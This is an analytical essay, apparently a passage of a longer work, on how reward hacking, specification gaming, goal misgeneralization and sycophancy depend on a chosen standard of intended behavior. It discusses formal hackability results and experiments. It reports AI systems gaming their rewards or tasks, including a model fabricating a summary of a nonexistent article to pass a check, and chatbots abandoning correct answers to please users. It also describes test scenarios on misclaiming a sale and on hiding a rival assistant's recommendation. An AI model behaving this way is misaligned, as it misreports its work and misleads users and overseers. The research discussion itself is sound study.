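# What "Intended Behavior" Means in Reward Hacking, Specification Gaming, Goal Misgeneralization and Sycophancy

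## What do the four failure labels say, and what do they have in common?

Reward hacking, specification gaming, goal misgeneralization and sycophancy are names for failures of artificial intelligence (AI) systems. In each, the system works toward something other than what it should, and often does so very well. The names come mostly from AI alignment, the field that studies how AI systems come to pursue unwanted goals and how to prevent it.

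When people apply any of the four labels, they compare a system's behavior with a standard of what should have happened, called the *reference*. The reference is usually intended behavior, meaning what a designer or user wanted the system to do. Nobody notices the reference when everyone shares it, but if people disagree about it or never settled it, it becomes unclear what the label means.

### Reward, policy and training

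Many of the standard examples come from reinforcement learning, in which a program called the agent takes actions in an environment, such as a video game, and receives a number, the reward, after each step. The *reward function* is the rule that produces these numbers. The *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions, and in modern systems it is usually a neural network with many adjustable parameters. Training means running the policy, adding up the reward it collects, and adjusting the parameters so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that the policy therefore optimizes the reward that someone implemented, "not the intent imagined by the designer".

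A reward function is one kind of *specification*, the general word for whatever the designers actually give a system to aim at. Other kinds include written instructions and sets of tests that a program must pass.

For many tasks, such as giving helpful answers, nobody can write a good reward function by hand, so designers use human feedback instead. People compare pairs of outputs and pick the better one, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and the policy trains on the reward model's scores. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, note that judging an outcome is often easier than specifying it in advance. They also describe how this method can go wrong, using the example of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that the human evaluator believed it had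 succeeded.

After training, a system encounters situations that its training did not include. Researchers call the difference between training situations and later ones *distribution shift*.

### The boat, the block, the coin and the chatbot

The best-known case of *reward hacking* is an agent that OpenAI trained on CoastRunners, a boat racing game whose goal, "as understood by most humans", is to finish the course quickly and preferably ahead of the other players. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, but none for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) recounts that the developers assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average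 20 percent more than human players.

The game score in this story is a *proxy reward*, the reward function that is optimized as a stand-in for what people want. A reward function that expressed what they want would be the *true reward*. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines reward hacking as the case where optimizing an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance according to the true reward.

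Krakovna and colleagues define *specification gaming* as behavior that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In their main example, the designers wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and they rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent earned the reward by turning the red block upside down, which raised its bottom face, instead of doing the difficult task of lifting the block and placing it on the blue one.

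The block and the boat have a lot in common. Krakovna and colleagues list the boat as specification gaming too, and *AI Finds A Way* (2026) treats "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" as synonyms. If their usage differs, it is because "specification" is broader and can include the training environment as well as the reward. Specification gaming therefore covers a simulated walking robot that exploited a simulator bug to hook its legs together and slide along the ground.

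Language models have made these terms less precise. The LessWrong post *Confusion around the term reward hacking* separates two meanings of the term. *Misspecified-reward exploitation* is learning behavior during training that the reward function rewards but the developers did not want. The boat is an example. *Task gaming* is cheating on a task stated in the prompt, regardless of what training produced the habit. An experiment in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) gives an example of task gaming. The researchers gave models a folder of small tasks, left one task file empty, and told the models that a loose automatic check would look only for an answer to every task in roughly the right format. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 made up a summary of an article that did not exist. The model was not being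 trained during that run and received no reward.

*Goal misgeneralization* requires a distribution shift. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on a game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and then moved the coin. The agent mostly ran past it to the end of the level, avoiding obstacles as competently as before. The agent had been rewarded only for getting the coin, so the reward function was not at fault. The *intended goal*, which the designers are presumed to have wanted the system to learn, was to get the coin. The *attributed goal*, which an observer infers from the behavior, was to move right.

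A failure to generalize counts as goal misgeneralization only if the agent still competently pursues a goal. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, studied an agent that had learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert guide. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. This was a failure to generalize but not goal misgeneralization, because the agent's behavior was too incoherent to count as pursuing a goal. When they instead replaced the expert with a guide that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the result was goal misgeneralization, because the agent followed the bad guide efficiently and collected one penalty after another.

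Researchers have extended the term *sycophancy* from people to chatbots. *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, a survey by Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), describes language models as sycophantic if they adapt their output to please users even when the result is flawed or incorrect. For example, a chatbot might correctly answer that the capital of Australia is Canberra, then apologize and switch to Sydney when the user asks, "Are you sure?" Some researchers attribute this behavior to training on human feedback, which rewards approval directly and truth only indirectly. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues therefore count sycophancy as a form of specification gaming.

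### Wishes, blueprint and behavior

Shah and colleagues use a scheme from Ortega and colleagues that distinguishes three objectives. The *ideal objective* ("wishes") is the hypothetical objective that describes the good behavior designers have in mind. The *design objective* ("blueprint") is the one they actually use to build the system, such as a reward function. The *revealed objective* ("behavior") is the one that best describes what the system does. Specification gaming is a gap between wishes and blueprint, which many writers call outer misalignment. Goal misgeneralization is a gap between blueprint and behavior, or inner misalignment.

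| Case | Wishes | Blueprint | Behavior | Where the gap lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat | Finish the race quickly | Points for hitting targets | Circle and hit targets | Wishes and blueprint |
| Lego block | Red block on top of blue block | Height of the red block's bottom face | Turn the red block over | Wishes and blueprint |
| Coin | Get the coin | Reward for reaching the coin | Run to the end of the level | Blueprint and behavior |
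| Chatbot | Keep a right answer | Scores learned from human ratings | Drop the answer when the user objects | Depends on the ratings |

The chatbot's row has no fixed answer because "sycophancy" describes a behavior without specifying its cause. If raters preferred answers that gave in to an objection, training rewarded giving in, and the fault is a mismatch between what the developers wanted and what they specified. If raters always preferred the correct answer but never saw a user challenge one, the ratings were sound and the model generalized badly from them. A user who reads the chatbot's apology can't tell which of these happened.

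The table also shows that the standard differs between labels. Specification gaming is a mismatch between the blueprint and the wishes. For goal misgeneralization, the blueprint itself is the standard, and in the definition by Shah and colleagues the intended goal comes from the scoring function used in training. The behavior column still requires interpretation, even though this standard seems firmer because anyone can read a reward function's code, while a wish exists only in somebody's head, if it exists at all. Shah and colleagues define goals relative to an environment, so the goals that fit a system's behavior in training may differ from those that fit it later, and behavior doesn't reveal a unique objective. They also note that several goals can fit the same behavior within a single setting. On the training levels, "get the coin" and "get to the end" described the agent equally well.

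### When the question has no answer

Anyone who answers yes or no to "Has she stopped smoking?" concedes that she used to smoke. Philosophers and linguists call such an assumption a *presupposition*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011), the standard mark of a presupposition is that it survives when a speaker negates the sentence or turns it into a question. On one common treatment, which Rothschild describes in a text also titled *Presupposition*, "John stopped smoking" is true if John used to smoke and no longer does, false if he used to smoke and still does, and neither true nor false if he never smoked.

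The failure labels work in much the same way. "The agent gamed its specification", "the agent did not game its specification" and "did the agent game its specification?" all presuppose that there was something the agent should have done. If there was, the label is true when the agent exploited a flaw to depart from that standard, and false when the agent met it. But suppose a student copies a reward function from an old project, leaves a robot arm running overnight with no particular result in mind, and finds the red block upside down in the morning. There is no intended result to compare the flipped block with, so a careful person would reject the question of whether the arm cheated.

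Philosophers disagree about whether a failed presupposition always has this effect. Bertrand Russell held that "the King of France is bald" is false because there is no such king. P. F. Strawson replied in 1950 that the question of its truth does not arise. He partly retreated in 1964, allowing that it is natural to call "Jones spent the morning at the local swimming pool" false if there is no local pool. Someone could follow Russell here and say that the student's arm did not cheat, but a bare "no" suggests that the arm did what it should. A clearer denial would mention the missing standard, as in "it was not cheating, because nobody had decided what the arm was for."

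Listeners rarely insist on this. If a man says he has to pick up his sister, people who didn't know he had a sister simply accept that he does. Linguists call this *accommodation*, and it goes smoothly as long as the new information is uncontroversial. Similarly, when readers of research papers learn that a model "gamed" a task, they supply an intended solution and assume the researchers knew what it was. This does no harm in the Lego block example, but it does more harm when the intended solution is itself in dispute.

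The word "unintended" can hide the presupposition that somebody wanted something else. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues define gaming as a high-scoring action that is unintended by a model's developers or users. "Unintended" might mean only that nobody had the action in mind. In that sense the student's flipped block qualifies, but so does every welcome surprise that scores well. Or it might mean that somebody did want something else. The definition evidently requires this stronger sense, since the paper elsewhere calls the actions "undesired".

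### Changing the reference

To test how much a label depends on its reference, we can hold the behavior fixed, change the reference, and see whether the label changes. The boat is a good test case because hardly anyone disputes its usual label. *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, a talk published by FAR.AI, uses it to suggest that people recognize reward hacking when they see it but struggle to define it formally.

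Whether the boat failed depends on the reference its behavior is compared with, even if every turn in the lagoon, every collision and every point stays the same. If the reference is finishing the race, the agent hacked its reward. If the reference is the highest possible score, it did what it should have done, and did it better than the human players. The second reference is plausible. OpenAI had put the game into an internal benchmark for reinforcement learning systems, and Krakovna and colleagues observe that, for someone developing learning algorithms, it doesn't matter whether the agent wins through a loophole, and finding one is even a good sign. If nobody had any view about what the boat should do, the points and the unfinished course would be the same, but there would be no basis for the label. People who see a failure in the video are therefore relying partly on their knowledge that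 this is a race.

The verdict can depend on a reference without being arbitrary, just as whether a train is late can depend on a definite timetable. For the boat, the reference is well supported by how most people understand a racing game and by what OpenAI reported having assumed about the score. The test shows only that anyone who uses the label needs to explain the reference.

That reference can be a fact or a norm rather than an intention. For the chatbot, it is the fact that Canberra is the capital of Australia, which is true whatever the developers had in mind. If the capital were Sydney, the same apology would be an honest correction. For an example of a norm, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built a task in which a model working in sales is short of its quota on the last day of the quarter and can log another person's sale as its own. Doing so would break the rules about what counts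 as a valid sale, even if no developer ever thought of it.

Somebody's interest can also serve as the standard. In another of their tasks, the model sorts a user's email, and a colleague's message recommends switching to a better email assistant. The researchers compared how often the model told the user to ignore that message with how often it did so when the message recommended a new Slack assistant. The user may never have formed any intention about such messages, but has an obvious interest in hearing about a better tool.

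## Does the formal definition of reward hacking say which reward is the true one?

The formal definition does not say which reward is the true one. Under the best-known version, reward hacking is possible when two reward functions rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. The result is the same whichever function we call "true", so someone has to decide that beforehand. In the standard experiments, the researchers chose the true reward themselves. Some of their choices are hard to dispute, but a reasonable person could reverse others.

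### The cleaning robot

The *value* of a policy π under a reward function, written J(π), is the total reward that the policy collects on average. Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions R₁ and R₂ *hackable*, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In words, π′ is better than π under R₁ but worse under R₂. If the set contains no such pair of policies, the two functions are *unhackable*. They can be unhackable even if one function values two policies equally and the other prefers one of them.

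Their example is a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. A policy is a choice of rooms, so there are eight. The owner wants the whole house clean and cares equally about each room, which gives a true reward of [1, 1, 1], one point per room. The proxy reward is [1, 0, 0], which pays only for the attic. Two of the eight policies are enough to show that these rewards form a hackable pair:

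| Policy | Value under [1, 1, 1] | Value under [1, 0, 0] |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the attic only | 1 | 1 |
| Clean the bedroom and the kitchen | 2 | 0 |

The two rewards can also be swapped. If the owner is about to rent out the attic and cares only about that room, while the manufacturer has built the robot to earn a point for every room, the true reward is [1, 0, 0] and the proxy is [1, 1, 1]. The numbers in the table stay the same. A robot that switches from the attic to the other two rooms raises its proxy reward from 1 to 2 and lowers the true reward from 1 to 0. The pair is still hackable, because swapping the rewards only switches the two inequalities.

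Swapping the true reward and the proxy does matter to the owners. A robot that fully optimizes [1, 1, 1] cleans all three rooms, so the owner who cares only about the attic gets everything they wanted. A robot that fully optimizes [1, 0, 0] may stop after the attic, leaving the owner who wanted a clean house with one clean room out of three. Hackability means only that some change in policy raises one reward and lowers the other. Skalse and colleagues chose this cautious condition because nobody can predict which policies training will pass through or where it will stop, and they stress that a hackable pair need not lead to hacking.

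### What the authors say about the symmetry

Skalse and colleagues call the symmetry "counter-intuitive", because the proxy and true reward they set out to study play different roles. They consider two ways of breaking it. The first is to look only at sequences of policies along which the proxy reward keeps rising, but this changes nothing, because any two policies that make a pair hackable form such a sequence. The second is to look only at policies that do nearly as well as possible on the proxy, but their main impossibility result still holds for those policies.

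"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" lists the symmetry of its definition as a limitation. A policy with a low proxy reward and a high true reward is enough to make a pair of reward functions hackable, even if training on the proxy would never find that policy. For example, an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. Simple policies of this kind are more worrying, because they could appear early in training and lead people to trust a proxy that later fails. The paper suggests that future work weigh policies by how likely training is to reach them.

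These remarks are about which reward training optimizes, and that does distinguish the two rewards. The agent is trained to increase the reward it receives, so anyone can find the proxy by reading the code. But nothing in the code identifies the other reward as what people want.

The paper also defines a relation that is not symmetric. One reward *simplifies* another if it gives equal value to some policies that the other ranks differently, without reversing any of the other's rankings or adding new ones. On the robot's eight policies, [1, 1, 1] simplifies [1, 1.5, 2] because it values all rooms equally, while [1, 1.5, 2] ranks the kitchen above the bedroom and the bedroom above the attic. This shows which reward is coarser, but that reward may still be the true one. If the owner doesn't care which room the robot cleans, the true reward is [1, 1, 1], and [1, 1.5, 2] would be a proxy that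 includes preferences the owner doesn't have.

The mathematics is sound even though it leaves the true reward unspecified. A statistician can likewise define the error of an estimate as its distance from the true value without knowing that value. The symmetry is also useful, because a designer who is unsure which of two rewards is right can apply the results in both directions. However, an estimated quantity such as a mountain's height exists whether or not anyone measures it, and it is less clear that a true reward always does.

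### Almost every proxy is hackable

Two more terms are needed for the main result. A reward function is *trivial* on a set of policies if it gives all of them the same value, and two reward functions are *equivalent* if they rank all the policies in the same order. Theorem 1 of Skalse and colleagues covers any environment with finitely many states and actions:

If a set of policies contains an open set, then any two reward functions that are non-trivial and unhackable on those policies are equivalent on them.

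The open-set condition concerns the probabilities that a policy assigns to each action in each state. A set of policies contains an open set if it includes some policy and every other policy whose probabilities are close enough to that policy's. The set of all policies meets this condition, and so do many smaller sets.

The proof uses the fact that value is a weighted sum. If F(s, a) is how often a policy takes action a in state s, with later visits counting for less, then J(π) is the sum of R(s, a) × F(s, a) over all states and actions. Policies of equal value therefore lie on a flat surface in the space of these visit counts. Each of the two rewards has such a surface through any given policy inside the open set. If the two surfaces differ, they cross, and a wedge between them contains policies that are better than the given one under one reward and worse under the other. Unhackable rewards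 must therefore share their surfaces and increase in the same direction, so they rank policies identically.

In the cleaning robot example, allowing random behavior can make an unhackable pair of rewards hackable. If the true reward is [1, 1, 1] and the proxy is [1, 1, 0], the pair is unhackable on the eight fixed policies, because the kitchen, which the proxy leaves out, can never outweigh a room that the proxy counts. If the robot can also act at random, it could clean the attic half the time instead of always cleaning the kitchen. Cleaning the attic half the time has a higher proxy value (0.5 rather than 0) but a lower true value (0.5 rather than 1), so the pair is now hackable.

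Skalse and colleagues use the theorem to warn against rewards for narrow tasks. If the true reward covers everything a person values, a reward that covers only washing the dishes will be hackable with respect to it. They conclude that reward functions would have to encode broad human values or risk hacking, and that methods that don't rely on optimizing a reward may be more promising.

### Two people and one proxy

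Theorem 1 has another consequence, which Skalse and colleagues do not draw. Suppose Ada and Ben share a robot and each has a non-trivial true reward. They want a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable for both of them on a set of policies that contains an open set. By the theorem, the proxy must rank the policies in this set as Ada does and also as Ben does. So if they rank even one pair of these policies differently, every non-trivial proxy is hackable for at least one of them.

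Training the robot on a compromise between Ada's and Ben's rewards doesn't help, because the compromise can be hackable with respect to both. Suppose Ada's reward is [1, 1, 1], Ben's is [1, 1, 3], and the robot is trained on the average, [1, 1, 2]. Switching from always cleaning the attic to cleaning the kitchen six times out of ten raises the averaged reward from 1 to 1.2 but lowers Ada's from 1 to 0.6. Switching from cleaning the kitchen four times out of ten to always cleaning the attic raises the averaged reward from 0.8 to 1 but lowers Ben's from 1.2 to 1.

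A trivial proxy would be safe for everyone, but it gives the robot no reason to prefer one behavior over another. Trivial proxies are also why the argument needs Theorem 1. Unhackability is not transitive, since a constant reward is unhackable with respect to both Ada's reward and Ben's, however much Ada and Ben disagree. Equivalence is transitive, and Theorem 1 shows that unhackability implies equivalence when neither reward is trivial.

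The result is weaker if the robot has only a finite list of policies. Theorem 2 shows that for any reward function and any finite set with at least two policies that differ in their visit counts, some non-trivial reward function is unhackable with respect to the given one but not equivalent to it. The proof gradually turns the given reward into its opposite, along a path that avoids trivial rewards. Some strict preference must become a tie along the way, and when this first happens, the reward function still separates some policies and has not reversed any preference.

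People who disagree can therefore sometimes share a safe proxy when the list of policies is finite. Let Ada's reward be [1, 1.5, 2] and Ben's [2, 1.5, 1], so that Ada prefers a clean kitchen to a clean attic and Ben prefers the reverse. On the eight fixed policies, the proxy [1, 1, 1] is unhackable for both, because it gives equal value to the policies they disagree about and they agree that more clean rooms are better than fewer.

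Theorem 2 does not guarantee that a shared proxy always exists, because it only shows that each reward has a suitable proxy when considered separately. If Ben wants exactly the opposite of what Ada wants, a shared proxy must give equal value to any two policies that Ada ranks differently. Any two policies that she ranks equally must also tie, because each ties with a third policy that she ranks higher or lower. All policies therefore have equal value under the proxy, which makes it trivial.

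Even the successful compromise can fail if the robot makes occasional mistakes. Suppose it forgets the kitchen one time in a hundred. Under [1, 1, 1], always cleaning the attic is now worth 1 and trying to clean the kitchen is worth 0.99. Ada's values are 1 and 1.98, which reverses the ranking, so the proxy has become hackable for her. More generally, a corollary to Theorem 1 shows that the theorem still applies when only nearly deterministic policies are considered. Learning agents commonly explore at random, so a finite list of policies is a demanding assumption.

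The two-person result rules out a guarantee, but Ada and Ben might still use a hackable proxy for years without harm if their rewards are close or training never finds the bad policies. Skalse and colleagues suggest ignoring reversals that lose less than some small amount of true reward, and under that standard people with minor disagreements could share a proxy. What to do about larger disagreements depends on whose intention counts, which we can't settle with a theorem about rankings.

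### Falling below a base policy

A definition that counts almost every proxy as hackable does little to identify which ones cause trouble, so Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) propose a different one in *Correlated Proxies*. They want a definition to distinguish sensible proxies from rewards that never had anything to do with the goal. For example, training an agent on the negative of the true reward would make the true reward fall, but they would not call this hacking. They also want a threshold, because a mediocre agent has not necessarily hacked anything.

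They use a *base policy* for both purposes. This is an ordinary, already accepted way of behaving, such as typical human driving. A reward function counts as a proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Hacking occurs when a policy π that optimizes such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy does:

J(π, true) < J(base, true).

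In the traffic simulator, for example, a few self-driving cars share a highway with simulated human drivers. In normal driving, commutes are shorter when average speed is higher, so average speed is a sensible proxy. But when the self-driving cars optimize average speed, they stop on the on-ramp and block it. Highway traffic no longer has to slow down for merging cars, so average speed rises, while the commutes of the people stuck on the ramp grow without limit.

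To prevent this, Laidlaw and colleagues subtract from the proxy reward a penalty that grows as the agent visits states and takes actions that are rare under the base policy. They prove that the resulting objective gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. The weaker the correlation r, the stronger the penalty must be to keep the agent near the base policy.

They tested the definition and the penalty in five environments. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, using the best version of the penalty for each environment. Higher numbers are better.

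| Environment | Proxy reward | "True" reward | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty | Training on "true" reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | Average speed | Short commutes | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | Health and economy | Health, economy and political cost | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | Low monetary cost | Low health risk | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
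| Language model | Small reward model | Large reward model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Not reported |
| Tomato garden | Tomatoes that look watered | Tomatoes watered | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In every row, an agent that optimizes the proxy alone does worse than the base policy, which is hacking by their definition. With the penalty, the agent does better than the base policy. This is strong evidence that the definition fits the cases people already call reward hacking and that the penalty helps.

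Every number in the last four columns, however, is a score on the "true" reward. The correlation between two rewards is symmetric, as hackability is, so the threshold distinguishes them only because someone has decided which one to score. Someone also has to choose the base policy. For the pandemic, the researchers used one that imitates a mixture of hand-written strategies and strategies that governments had used. An agent that barely beats this mixture has not hacked its reward, even if it falls far short of the −2.65 that training on the "true" reward achieved.

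### Where the "true" rewards came from

The case for the chosen true reward is strongest in the traffic and tomato environments. People use highways to get somewhere, so a high average speed doesn't help a driver who can never leave the on-ramp. In the tomato garden, the robot can stand in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to be watered, but hardly anyone would say the goal was to make them look watered.

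For the language model, Laidlaw and colleagues followed earlier work and used one learned reward model as the proxy and another as the "true" reward. The proxy had 70 million parameters and predicted human preferences, while the "true" reward model had 8 billion. The larger model is probably more accurate, and the researchers describe it as more robust. But they did not train a policy on it, because they "found it could be hacked with enough optimization pressure".

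If the larger model's score were the true reward in the full sense, a policy could not hack it by raising it, because a higher score would always be better. The researchers must have compared the policy's behavior with something else, such as their own view of what makes a good answer. They also had a third model compare the trained policies' answers with those of the base policy. With the researchers' preferred penalty, the trained policy won about 53 percent of the comparisons in the median run. With the more usual penalty, the policy from one run won only about 12 percent, and the researchers call this reward hacking too.

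The experiment can still be informative, because a rough measure can be tested against a better one even if the better one is inexact. But "true" here means only that the researchers used this reward for scoring and withheld it from training. Another experiment could use a different reward in that role.

Two studies used the glucose environment with the true reward and the proxy swapped. In this environment, an agent gives insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The example comes from *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, in which Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) took monetary cost as the true reward and the patient's health risk as the proxy. They had in mind a patient with little money, who might choose the treatment with the lowest expected cost, including the cost of hospital visits, over the one with the lowest risk. Laidlaw and colleagues later took health risk as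 the true reward and cost as the proxy.

Opposite behaviors therefore count as reward hacking in the two studies. Pan and colleagues found that policies with larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. At $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit, the safer treatment cost more overall, and they counted this as a failure. Laidlaw and colleagues describe a policy that gives too little insulin, because insulin costs money, and lets the patient's blood sugar drift far outside the healthy range. Most people would probably find the second failure more alarming, but each study is consistent and describes a patient who could exist. A reader given only the simulator and the two reward functions could not work out which treatment was the hack.

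### If political cost is not a goal

The pandemic environment raises the same problem with higher stakes. Its simulator, from *Reinforcement Learning for Optimization of COVID-19 Mitigation Policies* (Kompella, Capobianco and colleagues, 2020), models people who move between homes, schools, shops and hospitals. The agent plays a government that chooses among five levels of restrictions. The original reward had two main penalties, one for having more critical patients than hospitals could hold and one for stricter restrictions, which stood for economic damage. It also had a small penalty for changing the level too often, but none for unpopularity.

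With this reward, the agent did better than the researchers' best hand-written strategy on every measure they compared. Kompella and colleagues presented this result as a success, but warned that choosing pandemic policies is "a highly polarizing issue" and that the simulator was not ready to guide real decisions.

Two years later, Pan and colleagues used the simulator with a similar proxy that combined infections and restrictions, and they added political cost to the true reward. Policies with larger networks imposed restrictions earlier than those with smaller ones, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. The researchers still counted this as reward hacking, because imposing restrictions before the public could see signs of infection might lead to unrest.

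Suppose a public-health official rejects political cost as a goal and thinks a government should take the measures that protect health at the lowest economic cost, then explain them to the public. For this official, the reward that Pan and colleagues call the proxy is the true reward, and the early restrictions are what the official hoped the agent would find. An agent that optimizes this reward perfectly cannot score lower on it than the base policy, so it is not reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition.

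The accusation could also go the other way. If another government included political cost in its agent's reward, the agent might delay restrictions until hospitals were visibly filling up, because acting earlier would be unpopular. By the official's standard, that agent would have exploited a faulty reward. Both sides could agree on everything that happened in the simulation and disagree only about which agent had exploited a faulty reward.

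There are good reasons to count political cost. Elected governments answer to voters, and people may ignore the rules of a government that has lost their support. Someone who accepts only this practical argument, however, values public support as a means to health, and would want the simulation to model how unrest affects compliance instead of penalizing unrest separately in the reward. Someone who thinks public consent matters in itself would keep the separate penalty. Pan and colleagues' choice to count political cost is defensible, and their result is sound given that choice. It shows that an agent will neglect a goal that its reward leaves out, whatever one thinks of the goal.

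The choice of true reward also affects how people use the results. Pan and colleagues built nine proxies across their environments and found that five led to lower true reward. Three of the five concern traffic, where that choice is fairly secure, and the other two are the pandemic and glucose cases. The researchers also built a test for programs that detect misbehaving policies. One researcher labeled each policy as acceptable, problematic or ambiguous according to its true reward, and the test kept only the clear cases. Six of its 13 pandemic policies were labeled problematic. A detector that scores well on this part of the test flags policies that are bad if political cost counts, so some of its alarms would be useless to the public-health official.

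### Later work on the assumed true reward

Most later work still assumes a single true reward and looks for better ways to reach it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) represents the "ground-truth" reward as the proxy plus a correction. A person compares the trained agent's behavior with that of a reference policy, and the method adjusts the correction until the reward fits the person's answers. This needs fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. But any reward function equals the proxy plus some correction, so this formula doesn't determine which reward is the true one. If the official and a politician answered the questions about the pandemic differently, the method would correct the same proxy differently for each of them and treat both results as approximations of the true reward.

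The same freedom appears in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), which divides a learned reward r into a true part q and a spurious part s:

r = αq + (1 − α)s,

where α, between 0 and 1, measures how well the reward is aligned. The paper uses this to show how training can lower the rate of acceptable answers even when the reward model predicted people's preferences well. The equation does not identify the true part, though. For any α below 1 and any choice of q, some s makes the equation hold. Whether a chatbot's friendly tone belongs to q or to s depends on whether friendliness is part of what makes an answer acceptable.

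The method in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) gives less weight to a reward when human raters disagree about it, which reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6 percent in experiments. Caution makes sense wherever ratings conflict, but Singha assumes there is one true reward and takes the conflict as a sign that the proxy may be far from it. The method would treat two raters who understand a situation perfectly but want different things the same way as two raters who are unsure.

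Some work loosens the assumption of a single true reward. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) calls a reward misspecified when the resulting behavior fails to meet a particular user's expectations. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) replace the single true reward with the set of all reward functions that have a given correlation r with the proxy under the base policy, which they call the reference policy. They then train the agent to maximize its worst-case performance across that set.

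This approach is better suited to disagreement. If Ada's and Ben's rewards are both in the set and are put on a common scale, the worst-case score is a minimum for each of them. This doesn't contradict the two-person result, because the agent may still take steps that help one person and hurt the other. The minimum may be low, however, and it doesn't apply to someone whose reward is outside the set, for instance because it conflicts with the proxy under ordinary behavior.

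The set also depends on r, the correlation with the true reward, which nobody can measure because that reward is unknown. Liu and colleagues point out that the setting for the earlier penalty method was chosen by checking the true reward, which is impossible in practice. They instead chose r by worst-case performance, which gave 0.3 for traffic and 0.7 for the pandemic.

The researchers also tried a narrower version in which the true reward must be a weighted sum of known features. For the pandemic, the training features were infections, the level of restrictions and the smoothness of changes. When the researchers included political cost in the evaluation, the narrower version lost some of its advantage, while the general version still performed well. Political cost counted in the evaluation because the researchers had put it in the true reward, with a weight of 10, the same as infections.

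## What makes an unexpected solution gaming rather than a good answer?

An unexpected solution is gaming if it satisfies the specification but misses what somebody wanted. Surprise alone doesn't make it gaming, because good answers can be surprising too. In the experiments on proxy rewards, researchers at least chose a true reward before they scored the agent. In many of the best-known anecdotes, nobody had written down the full aim, and people worked it out when they saw the result. People tend to agree that a fake success is gaming, but they disagree more when the system really got the result by a route that somebody dislikes.

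### Move 37 and the flipped block

Krakovna and colleagues point out that, in cases like the boat, exploiting a loophole can be a good sign to someone testing algorithms and a failure to someone who wants the task done. Even when the purpose is fixed, someone has to decide whether an unexpected solution serves it.

Their example of a welcome surprise comes from the board game Go. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its 37th move in the second game was a "shoulder hit" on the fifth line. David Silver, who was there with the DeepMind team, says in an interview reprinted in *AI Finds A Way* that players learn to make this move only on the third or fourth line. Some people thought the operator had made a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and Silver says the move is now part of what Go players know.

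Krakovna and colleagues put Move 37 at one end of a spectrum of unexpected solutions and the flipped Lego block at the other, but add that "we don't have an objective way to distinguish between them". They explain the difference by saying that AlphaGo's task specification was right and the robot arm's was wrong. But a specification is right only if it matches what the designers wanted, so anyone who applies this test must already know the intended outcome. Krakovna and colleagues knew what a stack of two blocks looks like, so they could list what the Lego reward left out: the red block's top face should be above its bottom face, and its bottom face should line up with the top of the blue block.

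Move 37 is an easy case for a similar reason. The rules of Go determine which moves are legal and who wins, and DeepMind wanted a program that wins. The convention about the third and fourth lines was only advice on how to win. AlphaGo's move went against that advice but followed the rules, so it was unexpected and still met the reference. If DeepMind had wanted a practice partner that plays like a strong human, the same move would have been a flaw, and a reward for winning would have been the wrong specification.

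In a similar case from poker, the program Libratus sometimes bet around $10,000 when there was only $100 or $200 in the pot. Top players had avoided such bets because they associated them with bad play. Libratus beat these players, and large bets have since become much more popular in high-stakes games. Anyone who judged the program by the players' habits would have called its large bets a malfunction.

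### How collections of examples fill in the intention

By 2020 Krakovna and colleagues had collected about 60 examples of specification gaming. *AI Finds A Way*, published in August 2026, retells 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behavior, 16 of them new and firsthand. To present a case as gaming, a collection has to state what people wanted as well as what the system did. The basis for that statement varies a great deal:

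| Case | What the system did | What people wanted | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| NetHack, a dungeon game | Stayed on the early levels and killed monsters for points | Fetch an amulet from the bottom and return to the surface | The goal of the game |
| StarCraft II battles | Left the area it controlled, so that the game's built-in AI took over and fought | Learned agents that fight the battle themselves | The purpose of the research |
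| Hide-and-seek | Rode on top of boxes to reach the hiders' shelter | Strategies that a human might try | The designers' hopes |
| Walking robot | Fell over and pushed itself along with its hips | Many different ways of walking | The researchers' question |
| Fusion reactor | Steadied the plasma with coils meant for another purpose | Stable plasma without strain on the machine | Engineers' objections afterward |

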